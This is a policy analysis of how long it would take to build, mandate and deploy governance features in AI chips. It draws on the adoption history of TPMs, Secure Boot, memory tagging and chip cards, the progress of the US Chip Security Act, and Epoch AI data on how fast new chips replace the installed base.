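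So the forecast failed, as far as is publicly known. This is weaker evidence that the engineering is harder than expected, because the forecast depended on a concentrated effort. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne still described that effort as something a third party could undertake for $10 million to $100 million. They estimated 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to AI servers and 10 to 40 to design an open-source guarantee processor. These are small efforts by chip industry standards, so the lack of prototypes may be due more to funding than to technical difficulty. They aimed to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for anything built into the chip.

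CNAS suggests adding the features in stages, starting with firmware licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, then making devices tamper-evident, and leaving full tamper-proofing to later generations. Each stage would be useful even if the later ones were never built, and the early ones need little or no new silicon.

AI tools may shorten some of this work. Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have become much better at writing and checking code since then. Engineers describe circuits in code, so design, verification and firmware should benefit most, but factories still need months to make chips and people still have to attack real samples in a laboratory. Suppose a three-year project spends 18 months on design and verification and 18 months on the rest. Halving the time for design and verification would shorten the project to 27 months,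 which gains at most one chip generation on a yearly release cycle, and even eliminating that time would leave 18 months.

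## How long earlier hardware security features took to spread

Nobody has yet built a governance feature into AI chips and tracked its spread, so the estimates for these chips can't be tested directly. But makers of computers, phones and payment cards have been building security features into hardware for decades, and most of the relevant dates are public. Four dates matter for each feature: when a company or standards body published the specification (the design that others build to), when the first product went on sale, when new products normally came with the feature working, and when most devices in use had it.

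The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or a protected part of a larger one, that holds a PC's secret keys and records which software started the machine. As the PC's root of trust, it is close in design to the security module that CNAS proposed for AI chips. UEFI Secure Boot makes a PC's start-up firmware load only operating systems that carry a trusted signature. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) makes it harder for an attacker to hijack a running program by changing the order in which it executes instructions. The Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) from Arm, whose processor designs run nearly all phones, gives each block of memory a secret tag and catches any request that arrives with the wrong one.

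Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre AI GPUs encrypts a customer's data so the cloud company running the chip can't read it, and uses remote attestation to prove what state the chip is in. Chip payment cards replaced the magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy cheaply. Smartphone theft locks make a stolen phone useless until the owner enters a password.

| Feature | Specification | First product | On by default in new products | In most devices in use |
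|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | August 2000 | July 2002 | July 2016 | July 2025 at the latest |
| UEFI Secure Boot | April 2011 | October 2012 | October 2012 | July 2025 at the latest |
| Intel CET | June 2016 | September 2020 | Not yet | Unclear |
| Arm MTE | September 2018 | October 2023 | September 2025 on iPhones, not yet on Android | Not yet |
| Nvidia confidential computing | None (Nvidia's own design) | Late 2022 | Not yet | Probably 2024, by computing power |
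| Chip cards in the United States | 1996 | 2010 | October 2015 | About the end of 2016 |
| Smartphone theft lock | None (each firm's own design) | September 2013 | July 2015 in California | End of 2013 on iPhones |

The July 2025 dates are based on the spread of Windows 11, which officially requires a TPM and a PC capable of Secure Boot. Every processor that Windows 11 supports has both, according to Microsoft (2021). Windows 11 ran on 53.5 percent of Windows desktops in July 2025, according to figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter reported in DoNews' *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首*. Its share had passed 70 percent by October 2026, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). Many PCs still running Windows 10 also have both features, so the share of Windows desktops with both probably reached half some years before July 2025.

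### The intervals

| Feature | Specification to first product (years) | First product to on by default (years) |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI Secure Boot | 1.5 | 0 |
| Smartphone theft lock | – | 2 |
| Arm MTE | 5 | 2 |
| Chip cards in the United States | 14 | 5 |
| TPM | 2 | 14 |
| Nvidia confidential computing | – | more than 4, unfinished |
| Intel CET | 4 | more than 6, unfinished |
| Median | 4 | between 4 and 5 |

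The second median includes two features, Nvidia's and Intel's, that have not yet become standard. It will be between 4 and 5 years no matter when they do. Leaving them out would lower it to 2 years, but would count only the features that succeeded. For the five features with a published specification, the median wait from specification to default is already more than ten years. The waits range from 1.5 years for Secure Boot to 19 for American chip cards.

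The two longest single intervals were each about 14 years, and both were mostly delays in getting people to use technology that already worked. TPMs had been on sale since 2002 when Microsoft made them standard in 2016. European banks were issuing chip cards long before the United Nations Federal Credit Union issued the first American ones in 2010.

These figures depend on debatable choices. The TPM's 14 years are counted from the first public draft, which Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) dates to August 2000. But Microsoft's 2016 rule required TPM 2.0, a redesigned version that the group announced in April 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Platform Module*. Counting from that announcement cuts both the TPM's figure and the median for all seven features to about 2 years. The earlier date fits the question better, because PC makers and their customers had a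 usable chip for all of those years.

Few of the cases give a clear figure for how long a feature took to go from being the default to being in most devices in use. American banks took a little over a year, partly because they replace cards every few years anyway. TPMs took at most nine years.

### New silicon

CET and MTE both required changes to the processor, and they took 4 and 5 years to reach a product. Intel released version 1.0 of the CET specification in June 2016 and announced four years later that its Tiger Lake laptop processors would be the first to have it. Arm announced memory tagging (MTE) in September 2018, and it was discussing the feature early so that open-source software would be ready when the hardware arrived (Gretton-Dann, *Arm A-Profile Architecture Developments 2018*). Google had worked on it with Arm and with chip and phone makers since that year (Google, 2023).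 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, was still testing pre-production hardware from mid-2022 to early 2023 (Brand, 2023). The Pixel 8 went on sale in October 2023 with MTE available only as an option for developers.

Those waits were four years or more, whereas CNAS gave a range of 18 months to 4 years for adding adequate security to AI chips. The waits don't include the design work before publication, so a governance feature designed from scratch would probably take longer.

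Security features arrive sooner when they don't require changes to the processor. The first TPMs were separate chips on the motherboard, so a PC maker could add one without waiting for a new processor. IBM also had a head start because, according to Network World's *Trusted PCs*, it had put its own security chips in some desktops since 1999. It then opened the design to other companies so that Intel and Microsoft would support it. Atmel (2002) announced the first chip that met the shared standard, used in IBM's T30 notebook, less than two years after the public draft. Secure Boot needed only new firmware. Later TPMs can also run as firmware in a protected part of the main processor, which made Microsoft's 2016 rule easier to meet.

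The first product with a security feature may not withstand a determined attacker. Apple decided that the original MTE was too weak because one of its modes reports errors only after a delay, which gives an attacker time to act, and because it doesn't check access to untagged memory. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how Apple worked with Arm on a stronger specification, released in 2022, and built it into the iPhone 17, which went on sale in September 2025. From 2020 onwards, Apple's own attack team tried to break the design, first on paper, then in simulation, and finally on prototypes. Apple also cites published research showing that attackers can get around MTE on Google's Pixel phones. Apple has an interest in criticising a rival's phone, but its account suggests that a version meant to stop well-funded spyware companies took seven years from the first specification, compared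 with the five Google needed to get a version on sale. Governance features would have to stop similar attackers, some of whom would own the chips.

### Who has to agree

Secure Boot spread quickly largely because one company could push PC makers to adopt it. In September 2011, Microsoft said it would use its certification programme to make sure that Windows 8 PCs shipped with Secure Boot switched on, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Explains Windows 8 Secure Boot* reported. PC makers wanted the certification, so they complied, and these PCs reached shops with Windows 8 in October 2012. Owners kept some control, because they could add another operating system's signature to the list the firmware trusts, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*.

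Apple controls the processor, the operating system and the phone, so it could turn on memory tagging for every iPhone 17 at once. On Android, the chip designer, the phone maker and Google all have to act. Nearly three years after the Pixel 8 launched, Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) noted that Pixels were still the only Android phones with official support for it. But Apple still describes building the feature as a half-decade effort, so a single decision-maker mostly shortens the wait after the hardware is ready.

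American banks had little reason to issue chip cards while shops couldn't read them, and shops had little reason to buy new terminals while customers didn't carry the cards. Thousands of banks and millions of shops had to switch, and almost none did until they faced a deadline.

### Software and buyers

When memory tagging catches an error that was already in a program, it usually stops the program, which looks to a phone's owner like an app crashing for no reason. Brand (2023) ran a Pixel 8 with tagging switched on for nearly everything and was surprised to find no problems with everyday apps, although a colleague's phone recorded a crash caused by a real bug. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, began using tagging across its system within weeks of the Pixel 8's release, according to the project's own *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*. GrapheneOS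 still leaves tagging optional for most third-party apps because of compatibility problems.

Google has never turned MTE on by default. Android 16 uses it for a few parts of the system, and only for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode. A small project could do in weeks what Google, with far more resources, has not done in three years, which suggests that the obstacle was more commercial than technical. People who install GrapheneOS want more security and accept some inconvenience, while most Pixel buyers would notice only slower performance or a crash. Google launched the Pixel 11 in August 2026 with MTE disabled, and *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reported its return in December.

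CET also depends on software. In *Security by design*, Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would offer the related stack protection on supported Intel and AMD processors, but it generally protects only programs that developers have built to be compatible. There is no deadline for doing this, so adoption proceeds one program at a time.

The TPM is the clearest example of a hardware security feature that spread widely but went almost unused. By September 2011 more than 500 million PCs had one. At a National Security Agency conference that month, a speaker asked people to stand if they thought the technology was ready to deploy, and nobody did, according to Wilson (2011), in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*. Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'* reports estimates that owners left 99 percent of the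 chips off. Critics quoted there blamed the cost and inflexibility of managing the system, while supporters thought companies just needed to learn what they already owned. The critics seem closer to the truth, since the chips came into routine use only after Microsoft stopped relying on customers to turn them on.

Apple released a theft lock in September 2013 as part of a free software update, and about three-quarters of the iPhones and iPads in use had the update within three months. Owners could see what the lock did for them, and they did not need to buy a new phone to get it.

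### Deadlines

Deadlines finally made both chip cards and TPMs standard in new products. In August 2011 Visa announced a date after which the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips, would pay for counterfeit fraud in shops. The other big card networks set similar rules, and the change took effect in October 2015. About half of American payment cards had chips by the end of 2016. Petrol stations, which would have to replace expensive pumps, got extensions until April 2021. The change worked without a law because the card networks could decide who paid for fraud.

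Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* similarly required new PC models to include TPM 2.0 and have it switched on from 28 July 2016. The rule covered companies selling complete PCs, so many motherboards sold separately still came with the TPM off in 2021, as Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* found. Their owners discovered this when Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a TPM. Microsoft ended free support for most Windows 10 users in October 2025. A year later, businesses were switching mainly because staying on Windows 10 was becoming more expensive, according to Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026).

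Governor Jerry Brown signed California's theft-lock law in August 2014. It required phones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to offer a lock during setup. Apple's lock was nearly two years old when the requirement took effect. The law probably did more to speed up the rest of the industry, since Google added a comparable feature to Android in March 2015. But phone companies had already promised voluntary action, so some of the change would have come anyway.

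There are too few cases to separate these causes properly. Secure Boot had a single gatekeeper, needed no new processor and came with a deadline, and any one of those might have been enough to make it spread quickly. Two other cases give some evidence that new silicon and the number of firms involved each cause delay on their own. Apple had a single decision-maker but still took years because it needed new silicon. American chip cards used proven hardware but took years because so many companies had to agree.

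### AI accelerators

AI accelerators should be closer to the fast cases on most of these points. Few companies design them, and Nvidia plans a new generation every year. Most buyers are professional operators who routinely install firmware updates and run a narrow range of software. A rule for Nvidia and its main competitors would need the cooperation of far fewer firms than the American switch to chip cards did. Governments could copy Microsoft's approach by making the feature a condition of an export licence or a government contract.

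Nvidia's confidential computing is the best comparison, because it involves the same company, the same chips and much of the same technology. Nvidia announced the feature with the H100 in March 2022 and began shipping the chips later that year, but production-ready software followed only in 2024. H100s and their successors sold so well that chips capable of confidential computing probably made up most of Nvidia's installed computing power by then. Operators still have to switch the feature on, and the server's main processor needs a matching security feature. The H100 also couldn't encrypt traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the feature was poorly suited to large training runs until the next generation of chips. Although a single company made the chips, customers replaced them quickly and some wanted the feature, the hardware spread much faster than its use, as it had with the TPM.

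The main reason to expect AI governance features to spread more slowly is that they restrict the chip's owner. Microsoft explains that the TPM's first purpose was to protect a computer's owner and users. Secure Boot, CET and MTE also protect the owner. Theft locks and chip cards work against criminals, who don't control the device or the system behind it. Owners who disable any of these features lose some protection, whereas a developer who disables a cap on training gains computing power and might spend a great deal to do it.

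The TPM's history suggests that a governance feature would have to arrive working and be hard to remove. Owners with nothing against the TPM left it off for 14 years, so owners who dislike a governance feature can't be expected to turn it on. A feature that protects its owner is worth having even if the first version has some weaknesses, but a known way around a feature that restrains its owner could spread to every owner who wants one. The relevant date for a governance feature is therefore closer to Apple's 2025 than to Google's 2023. Opponents of the feature would also have much more reason to lobby against any deadline than PC makers had in 2016.

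Some of this resistance depends on the feature. A location check is a small burden on an honest data centre, and a cloud company that wants to keep buying American chips might accept it as readily as PC makers accepted Secure Boot. None of the seven cases is a good guide to how long companies would take to accept an operating licence, which lets someone else stop their chips.

Another problem is that the sample contains only features that reached the market and stayed there in some form. The Clipper chip, which never got beyond one commercial phone, would have no date in the last two columns. Adding every abandoned security feature would lengthen the typical wait, perhaps by a lot, and show that some features never spread. Most of the cases also come from consumer products, and all seven were chosen because their histories are well known.

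The record could be too pessimistic because nobody was in a hurry. Banks could afford their losses to fraud, and PC owners did not face an emergency that only a TPM could solve. Governments facing an AI crisis might set deadlines measured in weeks, and the American card networks showed how fast firms can move once delay costs them money. Emergency pressure would do much less to speed up the earlier stage of developing the chip, since factories can't make a chip that nobody has designed. CET and MTE each took at least four years to go from a published specification to a product.

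## How long laws and standards take

Visa and Microsoft each set a deadline by announcing one. A government would probably have to set the deadline for AI chips, and the best example of how long that takes is the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China. The bill has support in both parties and would require fairly little at first, but Congress has not passed it 19 months after its introduction.

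### Nineteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them, Bill Foster, a former chip designer, had planned something stronger. He had told Reuters that the rules should also stop improperly licensed chips from booting up, which amounts to an operating licence, but the sponsors left that requirement out.

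The U.S. House's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. In July 2025, CCIA, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade associations urged lawmakers to evaluate the technology with industry and NIST, the US standards agency, before requiring anything. A rewritten text from the same month, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended one of the 180-day deadlines to a year. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

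The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This looked like a safe route because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it also tied the chip measures to unrelated disputes. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defence bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

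Attaching a measure to the defence bill doesn't guarantee that it will pass either. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, and Congress left it out of the bill.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. Until they do, the committee's March version is the best guide to the deadlines.

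The evidence of smuggling also changed over those months. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing that Scott opened shortly after endorsing the measures, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

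Nineteen months is one data point, and most bills never pass. Congress can also act faster in an emergency. It passed the Patriot Act, a long and contentious law, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

### What the Act would require

The March 2026 text would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possibilities, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. If it chose periodic audits, the law would take effect without adding governance features to any chips. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule give smugglers time to move chips, and notes that nuclear inspectors make unannounced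 visits for this reason.

Commerce could demand only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which rules out anything engineers would still have to invent. Harder features come in a later stage, which starts with an assessment. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the assessment in the original bill would consider mechanisms that verify a chip's workload or modify how it functions, for example by slowing it down. These mechanisms are much closer to what a treaty on AI training would need.

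The dates below assume that the Act becomes law in December 2026 and that Commerce uses all the time it has.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Duty to report diversion | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
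| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require them if appropriate | Commerce "may" require them, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

So stronger mechanisms could be about four years away, and the change from "shall" to "may" means they might never come. These deadlines are maximums, as Rehman points out, so Commerce could move much faster. But the Budget Office expects the Act to add work for only about ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would have to finalise the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress, so Commerce seems unlikely to finish early.

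Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America. If that bill also took 19 months, it would pass around August 2028.

### Whether chipmakers could comply

In early March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The text the committee approved three weeks later lets Commerce accept audits instead, so the objection has much less force against the first stage of the current bill.

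It is also hard to reconcile with Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". That is only a sponsor's recollection, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia itself as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

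The two sides disagree partly because they have different features in mind. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Supporters were thinking of a firmware update, which IAPS estimated could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Researchers have already demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, so a one-year deadline looks achievable for that feature. The stronger mechanisms are untested, because nobody has built them into an AI chip.

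Industry is also divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the bill, arguing that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can help with US government audits. Nvidia had released the tool as an option a year earlier, and would not tell reporters whether it could prevent smuggling. The company may have acted because it expected the law, which would mean that a bill can change what chipmakers do before it passes.

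### How companies agree on a standard

An American export rule doesn't need a technical standard, because the Commerce Department could accept Nvidia's method for Nvidia's chips and AMD's for AMD's. But a verifier who checks chips from many makers needs them all to respond in the same way, so the makers have to agree on the message format, the cryptography, and the tests that show a chip complies.

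The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, develops standards in roughly the same way as most such bodies. Engineers from member companies draft a specification in a working group. The other members review it, outsiders may comment on a public draft, and the group's board approves the final version. Products then go through testing and certification. Getting competitors to agree takes most of the time. Members began work on TPM 2.0 after cryptographers found a weakness in SHA-1, the original TPM's hash function, in 2005, but the group didn't announce the new specification until 2014. The international standards body ISO adopted it a year later.

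Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their own data-centre chips, was developed faster. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it together in 2022 and released version 1.0 within about two years, publishing the circuit design and firmware as well as the specification. A working design settles many arguments that engineers could otherwise have for years over a document. Caliptra also had only a handful of founding companies, and they all wanted it so they could know that the chips in their data centres were running the right firmware. A standard for restricting those same companies would be much harder to agree on.

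Much of this work can overlap with engineering. Engineers can build prototypes from a draft standard, and the problems they find help improve the next draft. They can also write the verifier's software and the test suite before any chip exists. But a chipmaker can't safely make its masks until the working group has settled everything the circuit itself will do, such as how it checks a signature, and nobody can certify a chip before the factory has made one.

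### The longest chain

It would be a mistake to add up all these durations. Planners use the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If a project consists of several chains that run side by side, then

total time = max(length of chain 1, length of chain 2, …)

where the length of a chain is the sum of its steps. Suppose the stronger mechanisms need new silicon and that this takes three years, the figure that Petrie and Aarne pass on for a major architectural change. Commerce again takes its full four years from December 2026, so the requirement takes effect in December 2030.

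| When chipmakers start | Chips ready | Requirement and chips both in place |
|---|---|---|
| When the Act becomes law | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| When the assessment ends | December 2031 | December 2031 |
| When Commerce issues the requirement | December 2033 | December 2033 |

Only the last row equals the sum of all the steps, which is seven years. If chipmakers start at once, the legal steps determine the date, so hiring more chip designers would not bring it forward. Cutting the assessment from two years to one would bring the date forward to December 2029. Further cuts to the legal steps would not help, because the chips would not be ready.

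A shared standard would add its own series of steps. If companies took two years to write one and another 18 months to finish, manufacture and test the chips, they would be done by mid-2030, in time for the requirement. If the standard took as long as TPM 2.0 did, it would take longer than anything else in the table.

The middle row probably comes closest to what would happen without further pressure, since a chipmaker has little reason to design for a rule whose content Commerce has not decided. That schedule would miss the deadline by a year. Commerce could shorten the delay by publishing its preliminary findings during the assessment, which would take very little effort.

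If Congress responded to an emergency by passing a law in six weeks and Commerce issued the rule six weeks later, the legal steps would take three months instead of four years, but the chips would still take about three years. Supporters of early building therefore have a much better case for starting the engineering early than for passing the mandate early, at least if they expect a crisis to make lawmakers move quickly. This doesn't hold if chipmakers would start only under a mandate.

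### Treaties

Congress can impose requirements on American exporters, but a treaty partner has to agree to the terms and trust hardware that its rival may have designed. The government whose chips are being inspected also worries that the feature might leak secrets or let foreigners shut down its data centres.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything about the weapon's design. They built prototypes and drafted the legal agreement, but the governments never put the system into use.

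Technical preparation has gone better elsewhere. An international group of scientists began studying how to detect nuclear tests by seismic monitoring in 1976, when there was little prospect of a complete ban. Serious negotiations began in 1994, and diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years, probably helped by the earlier work. But the ability to verify the treaty has not been enough to persuade several countries whose ratification is required, so it has still not entered into force.

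For chips, the need to build trust is likely to delay a verifiable treaty, because foreign experts can't examine a design before it exists. Suppose engineering takes three years, mutual inspection two and negotiation three. If engineering starts when the talks open, inspection has to wait until the design is finished, and the parties can verify the treaty after five years. If engineers had finished the design before the talks opened, inspection could run alongside negotiation and the parties could verify the treaty after three years, provided that the negotiators wanted to limit something the feature can measure.

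Export-control laws might make this trust harder to build. Beijing denounced the American chip measures in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains, and Transformer reports that the tracking bill also seems to have fuelled Chinese authorities' suspicions about the security of Nvidia's chips. If China first encounters location checks as a tool for enforcing American sanctions, its inspectors may want to start again with a different design, and the engineering already done would no longer save time.

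## How fast new chips replace the installed base

A rule that covers every new chip can still leave most of the world's AI hardware unaffected at first, because the chips already in data centres keep running. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in service, grows and wears out. It is growing so fast that a feature in every new chip could reach most of the world's AI computing power within a year or two.

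### The turnover formula

Suppose that a share m of newly bought computing power carries the feature from some date on. We want to know what share of the installed base still lacks it t years after that date.

If total capacity grows at a continuous rate g, it is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. Doubling every 10 months makes g about 0.83 a year. If owners retire the original chips at a rate d, a fraction e^(−dt) of the original capacity is still running after t years. An average chip life of five years makes d equal to 0.2 a year, so 82 percent of the original capacity survives the first year.

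Dividing the surviving old capacity by the new total gives the old chips' share:

e^(−dt) ÷ e^(gt) = e^(−(g + d)t)

Owners bought all the other chips after the start date, and a share m of those have the feature. The covered share is therefore m × (1 − e^(−(g + d)t)), and subtracting that from 1 leaves

uncovered share = (1 − m) + m × e^(−(g + d)t)

The second term shrinks every year as new chips make up more of the installed base, but the first never does, because some makers keep selling chips without the feature.

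With g at 0.83, d at 0.2 and the feature in every new chip (m = 1), about 36 percent of computing power is uncovered after one year and 13 percent after two. If only 80 percent of new capacity has the feature, about 30 percent is uncovered after two years, and the uncovered share can never fall below 20 percent.

### Epoch AI's figures

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best public data on how many AI chips exist. The latest growth figure in its *AI chips*, from November 2026, is 2.6 times in a year, so g is about 0.96. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two figures are consistent because total capacity eventually grows as fast as sales if sales grow steadily. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a likely chip life of 3 to 6 years, so d is between 0.17 and 0.33. If every new chip had the feature, 28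 to 33 percent of capacity would still lack it after one year and 8 to 11 percent after two.

The value of m is harder to estimate because it depends on who has to comply. The table keeps d at 0.2 and assumes that each maker's and country's share of new computing power will stay the same as its share so far.

| Which new chips carry the feature | m | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | Lowest possible |
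|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| All except those that end up in China | 0.9 | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| Nvidia's only | 0.6 | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| Only those that end up outside the United States | 0.28 | 81% | 75% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. In January 2026, it estimated that Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the total, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Nvidia's share may be falling, since shipments of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

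The last row matters most for the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips sent abroad. Full compliance would still leave about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power without the feature. This gap would not hinder efforts to catch smugglers, who deal in exported chips, but a treaty would have to cover American data centres too. Nvidia might find it simpler to install the same firmware everywhere, which would put the feature on many more chips than the Act requires.

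### Why the literature says four years

CNAS allowed about four years after development for a feature to spread widely enough, while the formula gives two years for 90 percent coverage. Much of the difference comes from how much coverage counts as enough. With Epoch AI's growth rate and the feature in every new chip, the uncovered share falls to 5 percent after about 2.6 years and to 1 percent after four.

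The formula also assumes that all new chips carry the feature from the start, but chipmakers take time to switch over. Nvidia's Blackwell generation began shipping in late 2024 and made up nearly 70 percent of its AI chip sales by the quarter ending in April 2025, but Nvidia was still selling the previous generation, Hopper, late that year. If the feature's share of new chips rose steadily from zero to 100 percent over a year, 19 percent of capacity would lack the feature after two years instead of 10 percent, a delay of six to seven months. Buyers also need time to install chips. Epoch AI estimated that sales through the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter. With both delays, 90 percent coverage takes about three years.

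The record of Nvidia's chip generations supports a figure below four. In Epoch AI's data, Hopper chips, which include the H100, made up 3 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in early 2023, 49 percent a year later and 77 percent at the end of 2024. But 2023 was a boom year, with quarterly additions growing about sixfold a year, so it is a favourable case for fast replacement.

Epoch AI also finds that a generation tends to fall below half of the total about four years after its introduction. This does not confirm the CNAS estimate, because it counts from the launch of the old chips. Nvidia's Ampere generation launched in 2020 and fell below half in early 2024, about a year and a half after Hopper began shipping.

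### The old chips are still there

Old chips can still provide a lot of computing power even as their share of the total falls. With d at 0.2, about 67 percent of the old capacity is still running after two years, although it makes up only 10 percent of the total.

As a rough example, suppose the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grow 2.6 times during 2026, to 52 million, and every chip sold from January 2027 has the feature. In January 2029 the world would have about 350 million H100-equivalents, including 35 million without the feature, which is more than all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

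The old capacity still running would probably be larger than this, because a constant retirement rate assumes that owners scrap new chips as readily as old ones. The fleet is young. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of total computing power even if chips lasted forever. If every chip ran for exactly five years, about 95 percent of the old capacity would still be running after two years. In the example, that is 49 million H100-equivalents, and the uncovered share would be 14 percent. Ampere's total computing power fell by only about 2 percent between early 2023 and late 2024, though Nvidia was still selling some Ampere chips for part of that time. Leading developers also keep old chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as renting mostly on long contracts, so its chips stay in use for several years.

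Whether the remaining chips without governance features matter depends on what a rule limits. A rule on the largest training runs can work while a shrinking share of old chips stays in use, because those runs need many of the newest chips. A limit on total unmonitored computing power can't, because every old chip still in use adds to that total, no matter how many new chips are installed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that speed would pass the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in about eight years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the limits will have to fall over time, because better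 algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities. Old chips could therefore become more of a problem as they age.

Delay also matters most here, because each year before new chips carry the feature multiplies the stock of uncovered hardware by about 2.6. Starting in January 2028 would leave 135 million H100-equivalents without it, rather than 52 million.

### Chips nobody can place

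A treaty could deal with old chips by finding them and bringing them under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.4 million have other owners, some known small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no publicly known owner, but they expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

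That figure is only a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and a chip's owner may be known when its location and user are not. However, most chips with no publicly known owner probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, and intelligence agencies and chipmakers' sales departments know more about them than the public does.

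Existing chips get harder to find as the sites that hold them get smaller. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100s it needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most sites above 10 megawatts unless someone is actively concealing them, but they acknowledge that this rests on a single study. Inspectors would need to search only once, when the treaty begins, provided that they track every chip made afterwards.

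### Retrofits

Adding the feature to old chips through firmware would shorten the wait. If owners update a share r of the old chips, the old chips' contribution to the uncovered share falls to (1 − r) × e^(−(g + d)t). Named companies own about 78 percent of the chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. If all these companies installed the update and their chips were of average power, the uncovered share would drop to 22 percent at once. New chips alone would take about 16 months to lower it that much.

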